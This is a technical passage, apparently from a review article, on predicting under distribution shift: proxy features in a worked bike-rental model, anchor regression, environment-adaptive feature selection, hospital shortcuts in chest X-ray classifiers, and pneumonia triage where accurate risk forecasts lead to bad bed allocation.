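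Nastl and Hardt mention one case that might favour causal methods. Nestor and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records of 2001 and 2002, then tested them on later years. In 2008 a new record system changed how staff recorded measurements, and models trained on the raw records became much less accurate. Accuracy held up well when experts first grouped measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt suggest this would support causal modelling if the grouped quantities reflect causal relationships. But the grouping could also have worked because it removed differences in record-keeping, which an analyst can do without knowing what causes death.

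## Bike rentals and stand-ins for unmeasured causes

Missing causes may explain much of why causal features never predicted better than the full set on census and hospital records. If a dataset omits a cause of the outcome, a recorded non-causal feature can act as a proxy for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use a small model to work out which shifts make such a proxy harmful and which make it more valuable.

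### A proxy for the number of tourists

The model has two equations:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y
X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. C₁ and C₂ both cause Y, but the analyst cannot observe C₁.

Let Y be the number of bike rentals in a city on a given day, C₁ the number of tourists, C₂ the temperature and X the number of museum visits, each measured relative to its average. Tourists hire bikes and visit museums, while warm weather encourages cycling and keeps people out of museums. Museum visits do not cause bike rentals, but a busy museum on a warm day suggests that the city has many tourists.

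The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂ itself. Its error is C₁ + ε_Y, so its risk is 1 + 1 = 2. With X, the analyst can also calculate X + C₂ = C₁ + ε_X, which measures C₁ with as much noise as signal. The best guess at C₁ is half of this sum, and the prediction becomes

C₂ + ½(X + C₂) = 1.5C₂ + 0.5X

The error is now ½C₁ − ½ε_X + ε_Y, and the risk is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5, so adding X removes a quarter of the expected squared error. X would be useless on its own, because its covariance with Y is 1 − 1 = 0. An analyst who screened features one at a time would discard it.

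Suppose the museum's ticket counter becomes unreliable after training and adds independent noise of variance v to X. Half of that noise enters the prediction, which raises the risk to 1.5 + v/4. The risk of using C₂ alone is still 2, so including the proxy lowers the risk only when v is less than 2.

| Extra noise variance v | C₂ alone | C₂ and X, original weights | C₂ and X, refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
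| 0 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| 16 | 2 | 5.50 | 1.94 |

The last column gives the risk if the analyst refitted the model with plenty of labelled data from the new environment. This risk never reaches 2, so even a very noisy X contains some useful information. The harm comes from keeping the weight that suited the original counter.

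More variable weather, by contrast, leaves both models' risks unchanged. The extra variation in C₂ also changes museum visits, but X + C₂ still equals C₁ + ε_X.

The weights are useful only for prediction, since paying people to visit museums would raise the forecast but not bike rentals.

### When the unmeasured cause shifts

Suppose instead that the average of C₁ rises by δ in some environments because the city has become more popular. The equation for Y stays the same, but every set of recorded features now has an unstable relationship with Y.

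| Features used | Average of Y given those features |
|---|---|
| None | δ |
| C₂ | C₂ + δ |
| X | δ |
| C₂ and X | (3C₂ + X + δ)/2 |

Every row contains δ, so with enough data an invariance test rejects all four sets. A method that then predicts the average outcome does worse than C₂ alone, because it also leaves out the weather.

Yet X is more useful after the shift. A model trained before the shift on C₂ alone misses the whole increase in tourists, which raises its risk to 2 + δ². The model with X misses only half of the increase, because museum visits rise too, and its risk is 1.5 + δ²/4. At δ = 2 the risks are 6 and 2.5. A change in the relationship between a feature and the outcome, like the one Machlanski and colleagues found in the census data, is therefore not enough reason to drop the feature.

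### Anchor regression

An analyst who expects shifts of this kind can allow for them when fitting the weights. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do so with an anchor, a variable such as the date or place that helps to generate the differences between environments and that the other variables do not affect. If each value of the anchor A marks one environment, their method chooses the weights b that minimise

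E[(error − E[error | A])²] + γ·E[(E[error | A])²]

where the error is Y − Xb. The first term measures how much the errors vary within each environment. The second, weighted by the only tuning parameter, γ, measures how far each environment's average error is from zero.

- At γ = 0, the method ignores differences in average error between environments.
- At γ = 1, the method is least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which makes the average error in every environment zero if it can.

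An instrument is an anchor that affects the outcome only through the features and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Any difference in the average outcome between environments must then come from the features, so instrumental-variable regression can recover their causal effect.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which A is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + ε_X
Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

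H is a hidden common cause, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. The error of the prediction bX is

(1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y

so anchor regression minimises

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This equals 2 at γ = 0 and 5/3 at γ = 1, and it approaches the causal effect of 1 as γ grows.

If a new environment replaces A with a constant t, the risk is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The anchor regression weight therefore minimises the worst-case risk over all shifts of size up to √γ. The table gives the risks for four weights.

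| Size of shift t | γ = 0 (b = 2) | Least squares (b = 1.67) | γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal effect (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Least squares predicts better than the causal effect until the shift is twice as large as those in training. Anchor regression with γ = 5 does so until the shift reaches about 3.5.

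For linear models in general, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts act in the same directions as the anchor did in training, with up to √γ times the strength. The theorem does not cover shifts in directions where the training environments did not differ. It still holds if the anchor directly affects the outcome or a hidden cause, which would make the anchor invalid as an instrument.

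In the tourist model, if the training environments add 1 to C₁ or subtract 1 from it, equally often, anchor regression gives X a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). This weight is ½ at γ = 0 and approaches 1 as γ grows. In the limit, the prediction is 2C₂ + X, its error is ε_Y − ε_X, and its risk is 2 however many tourists arrive. Protecting against a shift in the unmeasured cause thus requires relying more on the non-causal feature. This also makes the prediction more sensitive to a faulty ticket counter, which adds v to the risk in the limit, compared with v/4 at γ = 0.

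### Choosing features with unlabelled data

Anchor regression fixes its weights before anyone sees the new environment. Often an analyst can observe the new features before the outcomes, and Zuo and Wang use them to decide which features to include. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), has four steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data.
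2. In every training environment, measure the error of each predictor and summarise the features, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose the predictor from the summary with the lowest average error over the environments. The selector can also give each predictor a weight and average them.
4. In the new environment, calculate the same summary from unlabelled data and apply the selector.

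This can work because different shifts leave different traces. A popular summer raises the average of X, more variable weather raises the standard deviations of both C₂ and X, and a faulty counter raises only that of X. Suppose β is the weight on X after training on pooled data, and m is the difference between the new mean of C₁ and its training mean. Dropping X lowers the risk when

variance of X − variance of C₂ > [2 + (2 − β)m²]/β

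With β = ½ and m = 0, the threshold is 4. The difference between the variances is 2 + v, so it reaches the threshold at v = 2, which is the earlier crossover. A change in the mean of C₁ only raises the threshold.

Zuo and Wang simulated all three shifts, with 20 training environments for each and 100 observations per environment. The average squared error on new environments was 2.11 for EACS, 2.29 for always using both features and 3.38 for using only C₂. Most of the improvement over using only C₂ therefore came from including the proxy, and being able to drop it reduced the error by a further 8%.

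The selector needs training environments in which the proxy fails. When none of them contained a shift, EACS had an error of 2.42, the same as always keeping X. It also needs reasonably clean data. When each training environment had five observations and the outcome noise in training had ten times its usual standard deviation, its error was 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always keeping X.

A more flexible alternative, which Zuo and Wang call a contextual predictor, lets every weight depend on the summary. It can gradually reduce the weight on X as the counter gets noisier, and its error in the main simulation was only 1.81. But it has more to learn, and its error rose to 2.35 after Zuo and Wang added five irrelevant features, compared with 2.14 for EACS. EACS also did better when the training shifts were at most half as strong as the largest test shifts, because the contextual predictor had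 to extrapolate.

### Two shifts with the same trace

It is not always possible to tell from unlabelled data whether to keep a proxy. For example, museum visits might become more variable either because tourist numbers fluctuate more or because the counter is faulty. The table shows what happens when noise of variance 4 is added to C₁ or to X and the weights from unshifted data are kept.

| Source of the noise | Variance of X | Covariance of X and C₂ | Risk with C₂ alone | Risk with C₂ and X |
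|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist numbers (C₁) | 7 | −1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Ticket counter (X) | 7 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The recorded features have the same distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only those features can distinguish the cases. Yet the analyst should keep X in the first case and drop it in the second. The same problem arises if the average of X rises, because the cause could be extra tourists or a counter that overcounts visitors.

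For linear models, Zuo and Wang prove that the means and covariances of the features are enough to identify the best set if any two shifts that change these quantities in the same way also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and on its covariances with the features.

When this condition fails, the analyst needs other information, such as a report that the counter is broken. Some labelled outcomes would also help, because X and Y are correlated in the first case and uncorrelated in the second. Without either, the choice depends on how much each mistake would add to the risk. In the table, wrongly dropping X adds 3.5, while wrongly keeping it adds 0.5. Dropping X therefore lowers the expected risk only if the analyst is more than 87.5% sure that the counter is at fault.

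### Results on real bike rentals

Zuo and Wang tested the methods on 17,379 hourly records from the Washington, D.C., bike-sharing scheme in 2011 and 2012. The features were temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The outcome was the square root of the number of rentals, adjusted for weekdays and holidays. They treated each of 730 days as an environment. They divided the days into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four.

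| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Lasso | 35.09 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features in all five rounds, so it predicted the same constant for every hour. Its error was 35% higher than that of least squares. The tourist model predicts this collapse to a constant when an unmeasured cause varies. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who had used the same records earlier, note that weather alone cannot explain the large fluctuations in bike use.

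EACS had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had about 13% less. There were only four features and the training days came from both years, so the contextual predictor had few weights to adapt and had to extrapolate little.

These gains support adapting the model to each day, but they are weaker evidence that proxies explain them. Zuo and Wang did not establish which weather variables are causes and which are proxies. In every round, their tuning procedure also chose a weighted average of the 16 possible predictors rather than a single set of features. In practice, anyone predicting rentals in the morning would need a weather forecast to calculate the summary, because it covers the whole day's weather.

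Anchor regression had almost the same error as least squares because tuning for average error selected γ = 1 every time. Rothenhäusler and colleagues had found a benefit in the same data by looking at the 90% quantile of daily mean squared error, which only the worst tenth of days exceed. A γ of about 2 lowered this quantile by about 10% compared with least squares. They chose that γ using the same held-out days on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

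For the 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. The two studies are consistent, since larger values of γ reduce errors on unusual days but lose some accuracy on ordinary ones. Someone who wants low average error has little reason to use anchor regression on these data, but it might help an operator who must avoid running out of bikes on exceptional days.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by the criterion that matters in use. An operator concerned about the worst tenth of days would hold out whole days and select the γ with the lowest 90% quantile. This still assumes that future days will vary in roughly the same ways as past ones.

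### Incomes and intensive care

The second application in Zuo and Wang's paper predicts the logarithm of income from 1,664,500 census records from 2018. The environments are the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. Nine variables, such as education, occupation and marital status, give 590 columns. Testing every set of columns would be impossible, so this version of EACS gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. A neural network learns the summary of each state at the same time as the weights.

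| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 0.6140 |
| Anchor regression | 0.6153 |
| Least squares | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 0.6168 |

EACS improves on ordinary least squares by only 0.4%, which Zuo and Wang acknowledge is small compared with the variation between test blocks. Least squares is a reasonable choice here, especially because it needs no data from the new state.

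Adaptation can also produce large errors. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with simple averages, standard deviations and proportions, the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, which looked very different from the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. EACS is less vulnerable because it can only shrink a shared model's weights, whereas the contextual predictor can extrapolate weights without limit.

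Anchor methods have produced clearer gains in medicine. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applied anchor regression and a boosted-tree version of it to data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. The improvements were largest for the databases least like the training data, as the theory of bounded shifts would suggest.

The same study varied the amount of data from the new setting. With very little of this data, the best model used only the external databases. With more, refitting an external model worked best. Once the new setting had enough data, the external databases added nothing.

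### Recalibrating an unstable feature without labels

EACS determines whether to use an unstable feature, but unlabelled data can sometimes reveal the feature's new relationship with the outcome. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how a stable feature makes this possible.

The coloured digits provide a simple example. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour agrees with it at an unknown rate c in the new one. Without any labels, an analyst can count how often colour agrees with the label that shape suggests. If the two labels are equally common, this happens when both are right or both are wrong:

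0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

If colour and shape agree in 30% of the new images, c must be 10%. The analyst can then predict the opposite of the label that goes with the colour, which is right 90% of the time. The shape classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images, but comparing its answers with the colours is enough to find this more accurate classifier.

The calculation requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment, and the stable feature to predict the label better than chance. This conditional independence holds for the original digits because colour depends only on the final label. It fails in the confounded version, where colour depends on whether the label flipped. Colour and shape then agree half the time in every environment, so the method would treat colour as useless.

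The full method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns a stable classifier with a technique such as IRM. In the new environment it uses that classifier's predictions as provisional labels and fits a second classifier to them using the unstable features. It then corrects the second classifier for errors in the provisional labels:

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + a₀ − 1] / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

U is the unstable features, Ŷ is the provisional label, and a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels when the true label is 0 and 1. The method can estimate both accuracies without true labels if the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate. When the stable feature is weak, the denominator is close to zero and small sampling errors have large effects, so the method needs more unlabelled data. Finally, the method combines the two classifiers by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds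 of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice.

Eastwood and colleagues tested this on artificial data much like the digits. The stable feature agreed with the label 75% of the time, while the unstable one agreed 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. In the test environment, ERM's accuracy was 9.9%, IRM's was 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting's was 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. They chose the settings in a labelled validation environment where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 60% of the time, and many users have no such environment.

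The method also reached 88.6% on a second artificial dataset that violates the independence condition, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. On the hospital tissue images in Camelyon17, however, it performed about the same as the other methods once all were well tuned. It would not suit the tourist model when the average of C₁ shifts, because no recorded feature then has the stable relationship with rentals needed to produce the provisional labels.

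## Chest X-rays from one hospital and from many

Museum visits improved the forecast in the tourist model because they carried information about an unrecorded cause. A chest X-ray can similarly carry information about the hospital that took it. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, anything in the image that identifies the hospital helps predict pneumonia, even if it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

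### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They used ordinary ERM to train DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
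| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The next table gives the AUC (area under the curve) on new images. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
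| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their drops in performance on the Indiana images were not significant, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise.

Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals was about as good as the network trained there alone. Its AUC of 0.931 on the joint test set seems much better, but nearly all the gain comes from comparing images from different hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia images in that test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ranks images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2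 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

The joint network also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. Its drop from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore probably due to an inflated internal figure rather than to any harm from pooling the hospitals.

A screening test also needs a threshold. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose one that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, the Mount Sinai network correctly cleared 43% of the images without pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only 9% in Indiana, where it would save radiologists very little work.

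### Why hospital markings lower the risk

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Removing the tokens would therefore not be enough, and the hospital signal is harder to delete than the colour of a digit.

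The odds of pneumonia show why ERM uses these clues. Suppose that a certain shadow is five times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it, at every hospital. The shadow then multiplies the odds by five:

- **Mount Sinai:** 0.52 × 5 = 2.6, a probability of 72%
- **NIH:** 0.012 × 5 = 0.06, a probability of about 6%

The best prediction from the same shadow differs greatly between the two hospitals, and a network that identifies the hospital can make the best prediction at each. This lowers the risk as long as each hospital keeps its patient mix and equipment. But if a third hospital has images that look like Mount Sinai's and a pneumonia rate of 1%, the network predicts a 72% chance of pneumonia from that shadow when the true chance is about 5%.

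Within a single hospital, a marking that appears on every image multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. But one hospital can contain more than one environment. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images. A model that relied on differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia could make errors when the hospital replaced one.

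Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference between hospitals. Mount Sinai cases were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. Most of its patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had an overall prevalence of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

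| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the gap in prevalence between the hospitals widened, the network did better on new images from them and tended to do worse on images from Indiana. Ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the two cohorts with the widest gap and 0.5 in the balanced one. Equipment and labelling rules did not change between cohorts, so they cannot explain the pattern by themselves. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the experiment supports balancing prevalence across hospitals before pooling their data. Balancing the groups helped in a similar way on Waterbirds.

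### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the data source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their negative images came from NIH, and their 408 positive ones came from an online collection that included figures cut from scientific papers. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images had a similar loss when tested on the first dataset, even though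 the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

They then tested other explanations. Simpler models did not transfer better. The gap also did not close when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the label meant is unlikely to be the cause.

DeGrave and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size mostly produced far smaller changes. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the odds.

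IRM could not fix this dataset if the two sources were its environments. Each source contains only one label, so a classifier that recognises the source classifies both perfectly and satisfies the IRM constraint. Methods that remove all information about the source would also remove the information about the disease, so the remedy is better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

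Testing a classifier at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a classifier could rely on either and still score well there. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may score well everywhere but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

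### Invariance methods on clinical data

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven specialised methods, including IRM, group DRO and CORAL. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records for 30,680 patients. The models were trained on three regions of the United States and tested on the South. The other tasks used X-rays, with two American datasets for training and PadChest, from Spain, for testing.

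The table gives the AUCs Zhang and colleagues obtained when they chose settings using only the training environments. The last column is for ERM trained on data from the test environment.

| Task | ERM | IRM | Best specialised method | ERM on local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Eight findings on X-rays | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.841 |

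The intensive-care data contained no harmful shift, since ERM did at least as well as a model trained in the South. Strengthening the invariance penalty there made predictions worse. The shift in the X-rays did hurt performance, but no method consistently beat ERM. CORAL's lead on pneumonia was smaller than the variation between ERM's repeated runs, and using local data improved performance much more.

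Zhang and colleagues also added artificial shortcuts to the intensive-care records. One was a yes-or-no feature that agreed with the outcome at a different rate in each training region and only 10% of the time in the test region. A model without this feature had an AUC of 0.879.

| Agreement in the three training regions | ERM | IRM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
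| 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

The specialised methods gained most when the shortcut was extreme, but even the best of them ranked patients worse than chance in that case. Choosing the settings in a separate environment, where the feature agreed with the outcome half the time, helped far more, raising ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM's from 0.347 to 0.733.

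Another test bears on Zheng and Teng's claim that varied environments help ERM. Zhang and colleagues created a shortcut by adding outcome-dependent noise to each patient's admission weight. They then widened the differences between the training regions while holding the shortcut's average strength fixed, which Zheng and Teng had not done. ERM's AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556 and IRM's from 0.386 to 0.557, so variety helped both methods but gave IRM no advantage.

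Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested methods that separate features of the disease from features of a confounder, such as the patient's sex in X-rays showing fluid around the lungs. These methods also improved on ERM when the confounder was strongly correlated with the disease in the training data, and the best models combined them with rebalanced data. Both techniques require someone to identify and label the confounder.

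### Ranking can transfer when thresholds do not

Newer networks still lose accuracy at other hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AUC fell less than measures that depend on a threshold, and that the choice of dataset affected the drop more than the choice of network did.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For DenseNet-121, average AUC on the findings NIH shares with Stanford fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford. On the findings NIH shares with Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 on NIH images to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise may be due to cleaner labels, because panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH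 labels from written reports.

The thresholds chosen at NIH transferred badly. At Stanford, the same network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8%, meaning it detected about one of 121 cases, although its AUC was still above 0.82. The network ranked the patients reasonably well but scored nearly all of them below the threshold. A new threshold would correct much of this without retraining.

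Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the regions that influence a prediction, could be used to detect individual errors. Adding a measure based on the maps to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. DeGrave and colleagues had recommended such explanations before clinical use. The result is compatible with that recommendation, because maps can help researchers discover a shortcut that affects many images without showing which diagnoses are wrong.

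### What each remedy needs

| Option | Labelled data from the new hospital | Data from other hospitals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation and a new threshold | Enough for a reliable test | None beyond the existing model | Does not improve the ranking |
| Local retraining | Enough to train and test | None, though a pretrained model helps | Keeps local shortcuts |
| More training sites | None for training | Labelled images from many hospitals | Unequal prevalence creates a shortcut |
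| Invariance | None for training | Labelled images from hospitals whose shortcuts differ, with each source recorded | No consistent gain on real X-rays |

Local validation needs the least data, but it can still take many X-rays if the disease is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points takes roughly 100 positive cases. That means about 300 consecutive X-rays at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and about 10,000 at Indiana's. Small external tests are easy to overinterpret, and *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) warns against treating results on its 79 external images as proof that models now transfer between centres.

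Local retraining can also handle a change in what the labels mean. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese radiologists to reread CT scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia in a public dataset. The radiologists judged only 33.9% worth reporting by local practice. A model cannot learn which convention a hospital follows from invariant features of the scan. On abdominal CT scans from a Chinese hospital, their pretrained model had an AUC of 0.705. Adjusting only its normalisation layers, which mainly corrects for differences between scanners, raised this to 0.714, while refitting only the last layer gave 0.768. Retraining the whole model gave 0.821, compared with 0.804 for a model trained from scratch on local scans.

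With very few labels, it can be hard to tell whether retraining has helped. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) adapted models that outline organs in scans, using five or twenty labelled local examples. Twenty worked better than five on MRI. On CT, its selection rule left one already accurate model unchanged, but also rejected an update that would have substantially improved another, because the gain on the few images used for selection was too small.

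Training on data from more sites helps hospitals most when they have little data of their own. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found this for health records, where training on several sites was only modestly better than training on a complete local dataset.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on the hospital's own data beat the specialised methods in almost all cases, even though it learns that hospital's shortcuts. However, their local X-ray dataset had about 100,000 images, which many hospitals could not match. They suggest invariance might be useful for models meant for worldwide use, where developers might accept lower accuracy at American hospitals to reduce reliance on shortcuts specific to those hospitals. Developers would need to train such models on data from hospitals that are as varied as possible, and validate them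 on data from a hospital similar to those where doctors will use them.

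## Pneumonia triage, where an accurate prediction gives a bad decision

The X-ray networks lost accuracy because hospitals differ. If doctors use a model that predicts pneumonia deaths to decide which patients to admit, it can do harm even at the hospital that supplied its training data, and even if its predictions there are correct.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested machine learning for this decision. The aim was to admit patients at high risk of dying and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that produces readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

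The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks because, although it had learned the same pattern, they could see and change the weight on asthma. They feared that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women.

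### Observational and interventional risk

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Patients | Risk of death at home | Risk in intensive care | Share in intensive care | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 30% | 6% | 95% | 7.2% |
| Without asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

The last column is E[Y|X], the observational risk under existing care. The risk at home is E[Y|X, do(home)], where do() marks an intervention that sets the treatment whatever the doctors would have chosen. If the doctors' choice within each row has nothing to do with how ill a patient is, the two kinds of risk are related as follows:

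E[Y|X] = P(home|X) · E[Y|X, do(home)] + P(intensive|X) · E[Y|X, do(intensive)]

For asthma, this is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 6% = 7.2%. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use that figure, and ERM will find it with enough data. But the figure depends on how the hospital currently chooses treatments, which a triage model changes.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and 185 intensive-care beds. The model's only feature is asthma.

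| Who gets the beds | Asthmatic patients in intensive care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 95 | 108 |
| Highest predicted risk first | 0 | 123 |
| Random choice, because the model ignores asthma | about 19 | 120 |
| Largest reduction in risk first | 100 | 107 |

Allocating beds by an exactly correct forecast causes 15 more deaths than current practice. Deleting the misleading asthma feature barely helps, because the hospital then treats asthmatic patients as if they were at average risk.

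Caruana and colleagues suggest deletion as one repair. They fitted a newer kind of model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The model has a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few interactions between pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care explains these two links as well.

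An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But someone first has to recognise that the curve is wrong for the decision, and the expert then has to guess the size of the correction. Accuracy on held-out patients does not help with either step, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data. A correct repair would therefore probably lower the measured AUC.

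### Why comparing hospitals may not help

If every hospital sends 95% of asthmatic patients to intensive care, their risk of death is 7.2% everywhere. The relation between asthma and death is then invariant, so neither IRM nor invariant causal prediction gives a reason to reject it. The training environments do not differ in how often asthmatic patients receive intensive care, which is what triage will change.

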